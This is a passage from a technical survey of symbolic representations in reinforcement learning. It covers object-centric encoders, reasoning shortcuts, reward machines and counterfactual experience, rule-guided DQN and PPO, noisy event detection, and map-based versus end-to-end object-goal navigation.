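If the encoder misses an object in Object Goal, the agent may walk into it and end the game without a reward. Merging or splitting objects causes subtler errors. Suppose Object Comparison, where the target is the object without a duplicate, shows two blue triangles, two blue squares and one green square. If the encoder puts both triangles into one slot, two objects seem to have no duplicate, and the agent has to guess. If it splits the green square across two slots, the target seems to have a duplicate, and no object qualifies.

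Small error rates add up over a game. If an encoder independently misses each of five objects in 2% of frames, at least one object is missing in about 10% of frames. A 50-step game would almost certainly contain such a frame. One bad frame may do no harm if the agent remembers the previous ones or can correct its course, but it can be fatal if the agent is next to an obstacle. Real errors, however, tend to cluster, for example when one object covers another.

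The measured effects of encoder errors vary. In the robot-finger task, SLATE sometimes split objects across slots and captured the finger poorly, but its agent still outperformed agents with single-vector encoders. In the 2D tasks, encoders that separated objects more accurately did not produce better agents, but their separation scores all lay between 0.91 and 0.94, so this is weak evidence about the effect of serious errors. An error matters when it affects something the task depends on. Slot attention recorded positions badly in Object Goal, but its agent still succeeded in 98% of games because it only has to get near the target. In the same task, IODINE lost colour information, and a network could read the right colour from its output only 66% of the time. Its agent succeeded less often, in 92% of games, probably because colour helps to identify the target.

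Contact between objects seems to be a particular weakness. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, built a world model that describes each object by its position, size and appearance. It reconstructed images better than DreamerV3 and predicted future images about as well, even with unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour. But the agent that learned from it did worse than DreamerV3 at lifting a cube. It learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps and then had trouble grasping it.

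The researchers examined 39 moments when the robot arm touched the object. The object's recorded position, size and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact. They suspect that this drift gives the policy false information just when it needs to be precise, but they have not tested this by removing the drift, and they ran only two seeds. They propose giving the policy a running average of each object's description alongside the current one, which would smooth out brief errors.

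### Reasoning shortcuts

Symbols can also be wrong while everything the system was trained to do works perfectly. Suppose a door opens if two lamps have the same colour, and each lamp is red or green. A network learns to label the lamps, but its only feedback is whether the door opened. The system applies the rule "same label, door opens" to the network's labels. Now let the network swap the two names:

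| Real lamps | Network's labels | Prediction | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | green, green | opens | opens |
| red, green | green, red | stays shut | stays shut |
| green, red | red, green | stays shut | stays shut |
| green, green | red, red | opens | opens |

The agent's predictions are all correct even though it has swapped the labels for red and green, an error called a reasoning shortcut. If the agent later gets the rule "cross the road when the lamp is green", it crosses on red. The swapped labels would also mislead a person who reads them to check what the agent is doing.

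The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle had correct symbols, but their policy relied on the wrong one. Deleting the opponent from the list fixed that, but deleting an object such as a lamp would not fix swapped names.

More examples of the same kind don't help either, because the swapped labels fit all of them. In this small case, a single labelled picture of a red lamp is enough, as long as the network treats all red lamps alike. A second task in which red and green play different roles is also enough. The training error doesn't reveal the swap, because it is zero for both the right names and the swapped ones, so someone has to compare the labels with the lamps. By contrast, when slot attention cut pictures of blocks into stripes, the error in the redrawn images was clearly higher, and Locatello and colleagues could spot the failed run during training.

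## Keys, doors and office errands: symbols for the progress of a task

Object lists and slots describe a scene at one moment. In tasks like the one with the key and the locked door, the agent also needs a symbol for its progress through the task.

### A machine with three states

A reward machine is a small diagram of states and arrows that keeps track of this progress and determines the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, explain it with a coffee errand. Their agent walks around an office of 12 by 9 cells, picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee machine's cell, and earns 1 point if it then reaches the office cell. Three states are enough for this errand:

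| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | agent reaches a coffee machine | Coffee in hand | 0 |
| No coffee | anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Coffee in hand | agent reaches the office | Done | 1 |
| Coffee in hand | anything else | Coffee in hand | 0 |

The agent chooses each action from its cell and the machine's current state. The 108 cells and two unfinished states give 216 situations. An agent that observed only its cell would sometimes get a reward for entering the office and sometimes not. Including the machine's state makes the reward depend only on the current situation and action, so Q-learning works as usual.

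The arrows react to events, which Toro Icarte and colleagues detect with a labelling function. It takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of events that occurred. Suppose a coffee machine is one cell to the agent's left and the office is two cells below the agent. The agent moves left, right, down and down, and the labelling function returns "coffee", nothing, nothing and "office". The reward machine switches to "coffee in hand" after the first move and to "done" after the fourth, which earns the agent the point.

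Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that someone has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. This is fair in a simulation, where the program already detects when the agent has reached the coffee, but a robot in a real building would need a detector for every such event.

### One step, a lesson for every state

Now let the agent wander into the office before it has found any coffee. It earns nothing, and an ordinary learner concludes only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. But the machine's arrows also show what the same step would have earned with coffee in hand, which is 1 point and the end of the errand. After every step, the program can therefore add one experience for each machine state ū:

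$$\big(s,\ \bar u,\ a,\ \delta_r(\bar u, e),\ s',\ \delta_u(\bar u, e)\big), \qquad e = L(s,a,s')$$

Here L is the labelling function, e the events it returns, δ_r the reward the machine gives for these events in state ū, and δ_u the state it moves to. One of these experiences happened, and the others are imagined. With a step size of 1, the value of the last step into the office with coffee in hand becomes 1 immediately. The value then spreads backwards to neighbouring cells, as in the column of three cells. When the agent finally finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

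The method is called CRM, for counterfactual experiences for reward machines. With Q-learning, it still converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The imagined experiences are accurate because the agent moves through the grid in the same way with or without coffee. If a full cup slowed the robot down, the imagined experiences would be wrong. CRM also needs a learner that can use experience its current policy didn't produce, such as Q-learning or DQN but not PPO.

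### Why the gain grows when reward is rare

Suppose a randomly moving agent finds coffee in one run out of ten, and then reaches the office in one out of ten of those runs. It will see its first reward after about 100 runs, or about 100,000 if the task has five such steps in a row. With CRM, the agent learns about the last step whenever it enters the office, even without coffee, so it doesn't have to complete the whole chain first.

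Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with learners that received the machine's state but didn't reuse experience. CRM learned much faster in the office. The gap was larger in a grid world inspired by Minecraft, where the agent has to gather materials and combine them. Plain Q-learning made hardly any progress there. In a task where a simulated two-legged robot runs back and forth between two points, CRM averaged nine laps per run. Without CRM, the same deep RL method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

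CRM doesn't shorten every chain. In another task, the robot had to pass five marks along a line and earned a reward only at the last. It couldn't reach the last mark without passing the others, so the imagined experiences didn't contain a reward any earlier than the real ones did, and CRM helped only in some runs.

Splitting the task into subgoals worked better there. An option is a policy for one subgoal and a condition for ending it. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained one option for each arrow of the machine, with a bonus for following that arrow, and a second policy that chose among the options. This agent reached the last mark in under 90 steps. In most other tasks, it learned fast at first but ended up with worse solutions, because each option is rewarded for finishing its own part quickly. If one coffee machine is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps away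 and 4 from the office, the option heads for the first and the errand takes 13 steps instead of 9.

The machine can also supply small intermediate rewards, a technique called reward shaping. The designer gives every machine state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from state u to u′. In the coffee errand, with γ = 0.9, Toro Icarte and colleagues' method sets Φ to −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "coffee in hand" and 0 for the end. Each step without coffee then earns an extra 0.09. Stepping on one of the office's decorations, which ends the run in failure, earns an extra 0.9, but the extra rewards for walking around without coffee forever also add up to 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 after discounting. Shaping adds the same total to every course of action, so the best policy stays the same. It sped up learning on the grids but not in the continuous tasks.

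In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues had a planner produce the machine from a goal and a hand-written model of what each errand requires and changes, so no one had to write the machine itself. The plan can leave the order open, for example by letting the agent get coffee and mail in either order before going to the office. The agent could choose only options that advanced the plan, and it learned unseen tasks faster than agents that had the same pre-trained options but could choose freely among them.

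### Scheduling subtasks in Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs down ladders, gets past a skull, fetches a key and carries it back up to a door. The key is worth 100 points and the door 300, and the sequence takes more than 200 actions. DQN often scores 0. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined a symbolic planner with deep RL to solve the room.

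Their planner works with six named locations, such as "lower left ladder" and "key", and a few rules. Under one rule, moving to a location puts the player there. Under another, a player at the key's location has the key. From these, the program derives 13 subtasks, such as getting from the lower left ladder to the key. For each subtask, a DQN-type network learns the joystick moves, with a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for losing a life.

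A third component, the meta-controller, tracks how often each subtask succeeded in its last 100 attempts. If the rate is below 90%, it gives the subtask a large penalty, and the planner looks for a plan with a better total. Untried subtasks start with a high value, so the planner tries them, much as DOORMAX headed for whatever it hadn't tried yet.

Over ten runs, SDRL's agent found the key after about 500,000 samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. The baseline, hDQN, a hierarchical version of DQN, still didn't reach 400 reliably after 2.5 million. SDRL's agent learned ten subtasks and used seven in its final plan.

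Lyu and colleagues supplied the locations, the rules and a program that recognised the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in the image. They argue that rough rules are enough, and their results support this. Their rules allow the player to move from any location to any other, which is far too optimistic. Three subtasks, including the one straight from the lower right ladder to the door, were too hard to learn, and the planner dropped them because of the penalties. Part of the gain over hDQN may come from the subtask definitions, because Lyu and colleagues fixed the start and end of each subtask, while hDQN specifies only an object to reach. The experiment covers only one room of the game.

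### Rules from small grids for large ones

SDRL's rules describe the world, and a planner works out what to do. Rules can also recommend actions directly. In DoorKey, the agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of a grid. It has to pick up the key that matches a door's colour, open the door and reach a goal, and it earns a reward only at the end. One rule for this task is

$$\text{toggle}(X) \leftarrow \text{door}(X),\ \text{locked}(X),\ \text{carryingKey}(Z),\ \text{sameColor}(X,Z)$$

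which recommends opening a locked door if the agent holds a key of the same colour. Rishi Hazra and Luc De Raedt had learned rules like this on a 5 × 5 grid with one key. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, in *Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used them to guide DQN on larger grids with more keys.

DQN acts randomly with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q value. ε starts high and falls during training. Their version, SR-DQN, changes both kinds of step. For random steps, each action gets a weight

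$$w_a = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if the rules suggest } a\\ 1-\rho & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the program divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities. The number ρ expresses confidence in the rules, and the researchers set it to 0.8. With five actions, one of them suggested, that action has a probability of 0.8/1.6 = 50% and each of the others 12.5%. For the remaining steps, the program multiplies each Q value by 1 + ε·wₐ. If ε is 0.5 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, a suggested action with a value of 0.50 rises to 0.70 and overtakes a rival that rises from 0.60 to 0.66. As ε falls, so does the influence of the rules.

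Multiplication helps a suggested action only if its value is positive. In DoorKey, rewards are never negative, so this is rarely a problem. In Taxi, the agent loses a point at every step. A suggested action worth −5 would drop to −7, while another action worth −5 would drop only to −5.5, so the agent would avoid the suggested one.

Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, carried the idea over to PPO in two ways. H-PPO-Product biases the choice of action during training. If π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives an action, the agent samples from

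$$\tilde\pi(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,m(a,s)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,m(a',s)}, \qquad m(a,s) = \begin{cases}1+\lambda\varepsilon_t & \text{if the rules suggest } a\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where λ, at most 1, is the trust in the rules and ε_t shrinks to 0 during training. At full strength, the rules raise one suggested action among five equally likely ones from 20% to 33%.

H-PPO-SymLoss leaves the choice of action alone and adds a term to the training loss. Ordinary PPO raises the probability of an action that turned out better than expected and lowers it for one that turned out worse, by up to about 20% per update. The size of the surprise is called the advantage, Â. The added term has the same form but compares the network with a reference policy π_ref, which consists of the same kind of weights as in SR-DQN:

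$$\mathcal{L}^{sym} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(z\hat A,\ \text{clip}(z,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat A\big)\big], \qquad z = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{ref}(a|s)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{PPO} - \Theta\,\mathcal{L}^{sym}$$

The clip function limits z to between 0.8 and 1.2, and Θ sets the weight of the term. With a confidence of 0.8 and one suggestion among five actions, π_ref is 50% for the suggested action and 12.5% for each of the others. When an action turns out well, the term pushes its probability up to 60% if the rules suggest it, but only to 15% if they don't. Since the advantage multiplies the whole term, the rules have little effect until the agent has earned some reward.

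### Results on the three tasks

Murari and colleagues tuned PPO on the smallest version of each task and kept its main settings for the larger ones. They compared their methods with plain PPO and a reward-machine baseline. OfficeWorld is the office from the coffee errand. In WaterWorld, the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

| Task | What the rules cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
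| DoorKey, 8 × 8, one key | which key to take, the door, the goal | All methods learn quickly |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8, four keys | the same | Product learns fastest, SymLoss catches up, the reward-machine baseline stays at 0 |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16, four keys | the same | Only Product gets close to the best return |
| OfficeWorld, coffee and mail | coffee only | Product rises fastest but levels off just above 0.65, SymLoss ends highest |
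| OfficeWorld, rooms A, B and C | all three rooms | Product rises fastest, SymLoss ends highest |
| WaterWorld, red then green | the whole task | All methods learn it |
| WaterWorld, also blue then cyan | red then green only | Product does best at nearly 0.6, SymLoss does worse than plain PPO |
| WaterWorld, also magenta then yellow | red then green only | Only Product reaches higher returns |

These results fit the formulas. Product changes what the agent tries, so it helps the agent find the first reward in long tasks. SymLoss needs successes to learn from and did best in OfficeWorld, where PPO could find them without help.

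SR-DQN also ended with the highest average return in OfficeWorld. An earlier version of the paper, *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports more than twice DQN's return on 8 × 8 DoorKey grids with several keys. Checking the rules added at most 5% to the training time. On the 16 × 16 grid with four keys, SR-DQN and its baselines failed. Product solved that grid, but it had 100 million steps, compared with 10 million in SR-DQN's longest runs.

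The reward-machine baseline was weaker than its name suggests, because Murari and colleagues used the machine only to add rewards for following the rules and making progress. They couldn't use CRM to reuse experience, since PPO learns only from its own current behaviour. In Veronese and colleagues' comparison, the machine also seems to have served mainly as a source of extra rewards. Adding rewards in this way, known as shaping, was the least reliable technique in the 2020 experiments. The 2026 results therefore show that advice about actions can beat extra rewards, but not that it beats reusing experience. The baselines might also have done better with tuning for the larger tasks.

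All of these grid worlds supply clean symbols. In DoorKey, the agent observes each visible cell as an object type, a colour and a state. People chose the vocabulary of the rules for this task and how cells map to facts.

### Plans as rewards and rules learned from seven arenas

Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, used a planner called Dylan to guide PPO on a DoorKey variant with more than one route to the goal. Dylan plans a sequence of subgoals and pays the agent a bonus for reaching each one in order, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO learned the task only with these bonuses. The planner is differentiable, so training can adjust the numerical weights on its planning rules. In one test, it learned in this way to switch between two search strategies. The rules of the game stay fixed. GPT-4o drafted them, people corrected them, and the environment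 supplied the symbolic states.

A system by Mitchener, Tuckey and colleagues, in *Detect, Understand, Act*, learns its rules from experience. It plays Animal-AI, a set of simulated arenas that test physical reasoning, such as whether an agent searches for food that has gone out of sight. A detector turns the image into facts about objects, and nine pre-trained options carry out actions such as climbing or exploring. In seven training arenas, the agent chose options at random and recorded the facts, its choices and whether it succeeded. A program that learns logical rules from examples turned these records into a ranking, part of which reads, in plain English:

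1. If there is a ramp, climb it.
2. If there is no lava, collect the food.
3. If an object hides the goal, explore it.
4. If nothing is visible, rotate.

The agent uses the highest rule that applies. On 900 unseen arenas, it beat the best entry from a 2019 competition in seven categories and would have come third overall. It needed more experience than the seven arenas provided, because the options were trained separately. The researchers also supplied the options, the vocabulary of facts and some background knowledge, such as that the goal exists even when the agent can't see it.

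### When the rules are wrong

Learned rules can contain shortcuts. "If there is a ramp, climb it" worked in the training arenas, but it would probably mislead the agent in an arena where the ramp leads nowhere. A person can read the rule and see this risk. The rules were also easy to change. When the researchers added an option for avoiding red objects and a single arena with a red object in it, the program learned a new ranking that included the option, and the agent's scores in arenas with red objects rose sharply.

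The rules that the 2026 papers call imperfect were mostly incomplete. In the coffee-and-mail task, the office rules don't mention mail, so once the agent has coffee, they direct it to the office even if it still lacks the mail. This bad advice may be one reason Product levelled off early in that task, but it can't be the only one, because Product also levelled off with a complete set of rules for rooms A, B and C. Neither group reports testing a false rule, such as one that recommends keys of the wrong colour.

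The formulas suggest that an agent could recover from a false rule. Product can at most double an action's weight relative to the others, so an action that the network gives a 1% probability rises only to about 2%. The advice also fades during training until the network acts alone. But it fades on a fixed schedule, whether the rules are good or bad, and the agent never corrects the rules.

The best setting depends on the task. In Murari and colleagues' tests, a small permanent bias tended to help Product in the longest tasks but slightly lowered its final return in the easiest office task. For SymLoss, a high constant weight often suppressed exploration. In SR-DQN, a confidence of 0.8 did better than values close to 1 and values of 0.5 or less. At 0.5, every action gets the same weight, so the rules have no effect, and below that the formula steers the agent away from the advice.

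SDRL chooses subtasks based on evidence instead of a schedule, and its planner drops those that keep failing. SDRL can also give up a goal. In a version of Taxi with a coupon worth 10 points, Lyu and colleagues gradually lowered the reward for delivering the passenger. When delivery was no longer worthwhile, their agent learned to collect only the coupon. An older planning agent with delivery as its fixed goal kept delivering.

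### When the event detector is wrong

A reward machine can't recover from a false event by itself. If the detector reports coffee where there is none, the machine switches to "coffee in hand" and has no transition back, so the agent goes to the office empty-handed. False events can be common even with a good detector. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) considers a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time in an office with two coffee machines among its 108 cells. Out of 10,800 visits spread evenly over the cells, 200 are to a coffee machine, and the sensor fires on 198 of them. It also fires on 106 of the 10,600 other visits, so only 198 of its 304 detections, or 65%, are correct.

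The method, Prob-IRM, therefore replaces the machine's single current state with a probability for each state. After the sensor fires once, the agent assigns about 65% probability to "coffee in hand" and 35% to "no coffee". If the sensor fires again on a later step, the probability of "no coffee" falls to 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%. The policy, trained with PPO, receives these probabilities along with the agent's position, so it can take this uncertainty into account.

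Prob-IRM also learns the machine and can replace it. At the end of each run, the program compares its belief with what happened. If the run succeeded, a 90% belief in "done" gives an error of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1, and a 10% belief gives an error of 2.3. When the average error over recent runs exceeds a threshold, a rule-learning program builds a new machine from the recorded events, and the agent adopts it only if it fits the records better than the old one. Rebuilding the machine after every contradiction, as earlier methods did, would fit it to the sensor's mistakes.

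Parac and colleagues found that Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than a version of PPO with a memory network in place of the machine. Prob-IRM requires an estimate of how often each sensor is wrong and certain knowledge of whether each run succeeded or failed, which a robot may not have. The researchers suggest that a human supervisor could judge whether each run succeeded.

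## Finding a chair in a real home: a labelled map between camera and policy

A robot looking for a chair also has to track its progress, but most of what it needs to remember is spatial, such as which rooms it has searched and where it passed a table. In object-goal navigation, the robot starts at a random place in a home it has never seen and is given a category such as "chair". It has to stop close to any object of that category within a limited number of steps. A modular system records what the camera sees on a labelled map and uses the map to choose its route. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into movements and has to learn what to remember.

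### Building the map

*Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) describes a modular system called SemExp. Its map is a grid seen from above, with cells 5 cm wide. Each cell has 17 yes-or-no entries, which record whether it contains an obstacle, whether the robot has already seen it, and whether it contains an object from each of 15 categories, such as chairs or beds.

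The robot's camera provides a colour image and a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Mask R-CNN, an existing recognition network, marks which pixels belong to which kind of object. The rest is geometry. If a pixel in image column u shows something at distance d ahead of the camera, its distance to the right of the camera's line of sight is

$$r = \frac{(u-c)\,d}{f}$$

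where c is the middle column of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The program turns and shifts this point according to the robot's heading and position, drops its height and marks the cell it falls into. A small network then removes noise from the map.

If a map cell is marked with the goal category, the robot heads for it. Otherwise, a policy trained with PPO reads the map and the goal category and picks a point to explore. Its reward is the reduction in distance to the nearest goal object, so it can learn, for example, where in a home a toilet is likely to be. A conventional path planner computes the route to the chosen point and issues every turn and forward move, so the policy doesn't have to learn how to get around a sofa. The planner recomputes the route after each step because the map keeps growing. The policy picks a new point only every 25 steps, so it makes at most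 20 decisions in a 500-step run.

### One step on a small grid

Suppose the cells are 1 m wide and the robot (R) stands in column 2, row 3, facing east. Its goal is a chair. The image has its middle at column 320 and the focal length is 400 pixels. The recognition network labels a pixel in column 520 as "table", and the depth image puts it 2 m ahead. The table is therefore 200 × 2/400 = 1 m to the right. For a robot facing east, right is south, so the program marks column 4, row 4. The map now looks like this, with # for obstacles, dots for free floor, T for the table and question marks for places the robot hasn't seen:

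```
? ? ? ? ? ? ?
# . # # # # #
# R . . . . ?
# . . T . ? ?
# # # # # ? ?
```

No cell is marked "chair", so the policy has to choose where to look. The nearest unseen cell is in column 2, row 1, two moves away through the doorway to the north. A trained policy may instead pick column 6, row 4, on the far side of the table, because chairs in the training homes often stood near tables. The planner finds a route of five moves that avoids the table, and the robot moves one cell east. If the next image shows a chair 4 m ahead and 1 m to the right, the program marks column 7, row 4 as "chair". The planner then computes a route to the chair without further input from the policy.

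### What the map and the labels add

Chaplot and colleagues trained SemExp and several other systems for 10 million frames in simulated copies of real buildings, then tested them in buildings not used in training. The table shows success rates on two sets of buildings.

| System | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end RL, colour and depth images | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| End-to-end RL, images and object labels | 15.9% | 3.1% |
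| Map, robot goes to the nearest unexplored area | 40.3% | 31.1% |
| Map, policy trained to see as much as possible | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| SemExp | 54.4% | 36.0% |

The largest gain came with the map and planner. Giving the end-to-end network object labels helped far less, much as labels alone did little for A3C on most Breakout variants. The end-to-end networks did much better in their training buildings than in new ones, and Chaplot and colleagues conclude that the networks had memorised where objects were and what they looked like. Ten million frames is also little experience for such a network.

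The labels on the map helped SemExp. Without them, its success rate on Gibson fell from 54.4% to 48.8%. With perfect recognition, it rose to 73.1%. On a real robot, SemExp found its goal in 13 of 20 trials.

### Sixty searches in six homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022; published in *Science Robotics* in 2023). They had a small wheeled robot, Hello Robot's Stretch, search six homes for chairs, couches, potted plants, toilets, televisions and beds. Each of three systems made the same 60 searches, for 45 hours of experiments in total. A search succeeded if the robot stopped within 1 m of a suitable object before taking 200 steps or colliding 20 times.

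The modular system, SemExp, used a goal policy trained only in simulation. The classical system used the same labelled map and planner but always explored the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end network learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in a simulator.

| System | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Modular | 81% | 90% (54 of 60) |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% (14 of 60) |

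The study's best-known result, a fall in success rate from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, compares two different versions of the network. The version that scored 77% failed all ten searches in the one home where the researchers tried it, so they used another version in the six homes. That version's success rate fell by about half, from 48% in simulation to 23%.

That version had also never trained with RL, so the study's main comparison provides little evidence about end-to-end RL. Fine-tuning that version with RL raised its score in simulation from 48% to 61% but lowered its successes in the test home from three out of ten to one, though ten searches are too few to show that RL does harm.

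The modular system succeeded in six more searches out of 60 than the classical system, which could be due to chance. In some searches, the learned policy clearly saved time. It found one couch in 84 steps, while the classical system took 181 because it went through the kitchen first. But the classical system still succeeded in 80% of its searches using a map, a planner and a recognition network, without any learned policy.

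### Why the network lost so much

Gervet and colleagues blame the difference between simulated and real images. They measured its effect on recognition networks, scored from 0 to 1. A network trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end navigation network faces the same difference at every step of a search, so its errors can build up.

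The map looks the same in simulation and the real world, because a couch is a group of cells marked "couch" in both. In the modular system, the recognition network processes the real images, and Gervet and colleagues could use one trained on real photographs. The goal policy never receives an image. The modular system also works with a different camera, whereas they had to retrain the end-to-end network for the robot's narrower field of view.

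The end-to-end network received object labels for every pixel, but it also received the raw images, so the labels couldn't protect it from the change. Gervet and colleagues suggest that future work could give the network labelled images in place of the colour images. That experiment would show how much of the protection comes from the labels and how much from the map and the planner.

The map also introduced errors. Five of the modular system's six failures came from the depth sensor. For example, noise closed a doorway on the map, and a mirror produced a nonexistent second bed. These errors hardly occur in simulation, where depth is perfect and most failures came from flawed 3D scans. In 157 of the 1,093 simulated runs, the robot reached a suitable object that the simulator's annotators had missed. The simulated score of 81% counts these runs as successes. Counting them as failures would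 lower it to 67%.

### End-to-end training at a larger scale

Two years later, an end-to-end RL agent did work in real homes. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network that receives only colour images and a description of the goal, with no map or depth sensor, and keeps a memory of the whole search. For the Stretch robot, it trained for about 700 million steps in 150,000 computer-generated houses, 70 times as much experience as SemExp had. Training took four and a half days on 32 graphics processors.

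In real homes, without further training, PoliFormer succeeded in 15 of 18 searches (83%) on a Stretch robot and 12 of 15 (80%) on a LoCoBot. An earlier end-to-end RL agent had succeeded in 4 of the 15 LoCoBot searches. PoliFormer's success rates are close to those of the map-based systems in Gervet and colleagues' study, but the homes and goals were different and there were few searches.

PoliFormer also addressed the image problem. It passes images through DINOv2, the general-purpose encoder from the tests of object slots, which Zeng and colleagues kept fixed during training. They consider this important for transfer, probably because an encoder trained along with the policy would adapt to the simulator's images. The transfer therefore depends partly on an intermediate representation, though not a symbolic one.

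A symbol still helped. Giving the network a perfect box around the goal object as soon as it came into view raised success in simulation from 85.5% to 95.5%. With boxes from a real detector, the Stretch robot succeeded in 16 of 18 searches, compared with 15 without boxes.

### Maps inside agents that were given none

An agent without a map module may still learn to store something like a map. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their own movement, yet they succeeded in 95% of runs in new houses. Agents without memory almost always failed.

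To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it at the end of a run into a second agent, which then made the same trip from the beginning. Path efficiency, which is 100% when an agent always succeeds by the shortest route, was 63% for the first agents and 85% for the second, because the second agents took shortcuts and skipped the detours. The copied memory helped equally on the way back, so it was more than a list of past moves.

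The researchers also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan from the memory alone. The overlap between its drawings and the real free space averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. The drawings often included walls the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. These maps contain no object labels, and the agents forgot detours that didn't matter for reaching the goal.

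The evidence is weaker for agents that can see. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the analysis on agents with a depth camera and found no conclusive sign of a floor plan in their memory. They suspect that such agents can succeed with simpler strategies. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) analysed 262 runs of a fast-moving real robot and reports that its memory held elements of the scene's structure and fairly precise plans over a limited distance. So it is unclear whether an agent like PoliFormer succeeds by building a map.

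Wijmans and colleagues suggested that designers might improve agents by building in a tendency to form such memories. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach by modifying a memory network to handle spatial information, and finds that the change improves long-distance navigation.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

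In map-based systems, the learned policy seems to matter less than the parts around it. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed one component at a time in simulation. Their best RL policy for choosing points on the map succeeded in 85.3% of searches, while a simple rule that picked corners of the map partly at random reached 83.8%. Hand-written rules for freeing a stuck robot added about three points, and a better recognition network added six. Recognition errors caused 68 of the 120 failures examined. People who steered through the same simulated homes with the same information succeeded 98% of the time.

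Networks without a map have overtaken map-based systems in success rate on HM3D, a common simulated benchmark. *GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 72.3% for its own network and 69.2% for InternVLA-N1, which also has no explicit map. VLFM, which uses a vision-language model to score areas on a map, reached 63.6%, and simply exploring the nearest unexplored area reached 31.5%. VLFM's path efficiency was slightly higher than GG-Nav's, at 32.5% against 31.1%. GG-Nav also worked on a real four-legged robot.

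GG-Nav learned by imitating 60,000 routes, not by trial and error, so its lead is no evidence about RL. The routes came from a program that steers towards the edge of the explored area. Such a program has to record which areas it has explored, so training involved a map even though the finished network doesn't use one.

Before it acts, the network also writes symbols, listing a box and an identity number for every object of the goal category in each image. With this list, the robot stopped in slightly the wrong place in 32 searches, compared with 85 for a version that received the same images but only output an action. In a third of the remaining failures, the goal object never came into view. Zhu and colleagues think a better memory for under-explored areas would help, and a map is one such memory.

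Other recent work mixes the two approaches. *P3Nav* (2026) trains a network that follows spoken-style directions and has parts for detecting objects and drawing a map. Removing either part hurt performance, and training all the parts together worked slightly better than training them separately. *IndustryNav* (2025) tested Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, in simulated industrial sites. Adding a small overview map to its camera images raised the share of runs that ended within 2 m of the goal from 59% to 81%, though this also required changing the model's instructions.

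Maps still have practical drawbacks. *CompassNav* (2025) argues that errors in the robot's estimate of its own position gradually corrupt the map, and that each module passes its errors on to the next. A flat map can also omit an obstacle. In a test by Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* group, a conventional system hit a high chair because its laser scanner measured at only one height and missed the upper part, while an end-to-end agent slowed down and got past it.

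End-to-end agents can thus transfer to real homes, which the 2022 results had made doubtful. Map-based policies can still learn from far less experience, since SemExp's trained on 10 million frames and PoliFormer needed hundreds of millions. None of these studies tested a map-based RL system and an end-to-end RL agent of PoliFormer's scale in the same real homes, so it is still unclear which is more reliable there.

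## Game rules written as programs

An agent can represent how objects behave by making its world model a program that takes the current objects and an action and computes what happens next. Schema Networks learned rules of one fixed form, called schemas, by linear programming. Ordinary code can express much more, such as an enemy that chases the player, but the agent then has far more candidate rules to choose from. Researchers have narrowed the choice by building in the assumptions that people bring to a new game and by having a language model propose the rules.

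### A short theory of each game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the first route, which they call theory-based RL. Their agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), receives a list of objects and describes each game in a small language called VGDL (Video Game Description Language). A description specifies how each type of object moves on its own, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game. For the puzzle Bait, it would read roughly as follows:

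- A box moves when the player pushes it.
- A box that touches a hole disappears, and so does the hole.
- A player who touches a hole dies.
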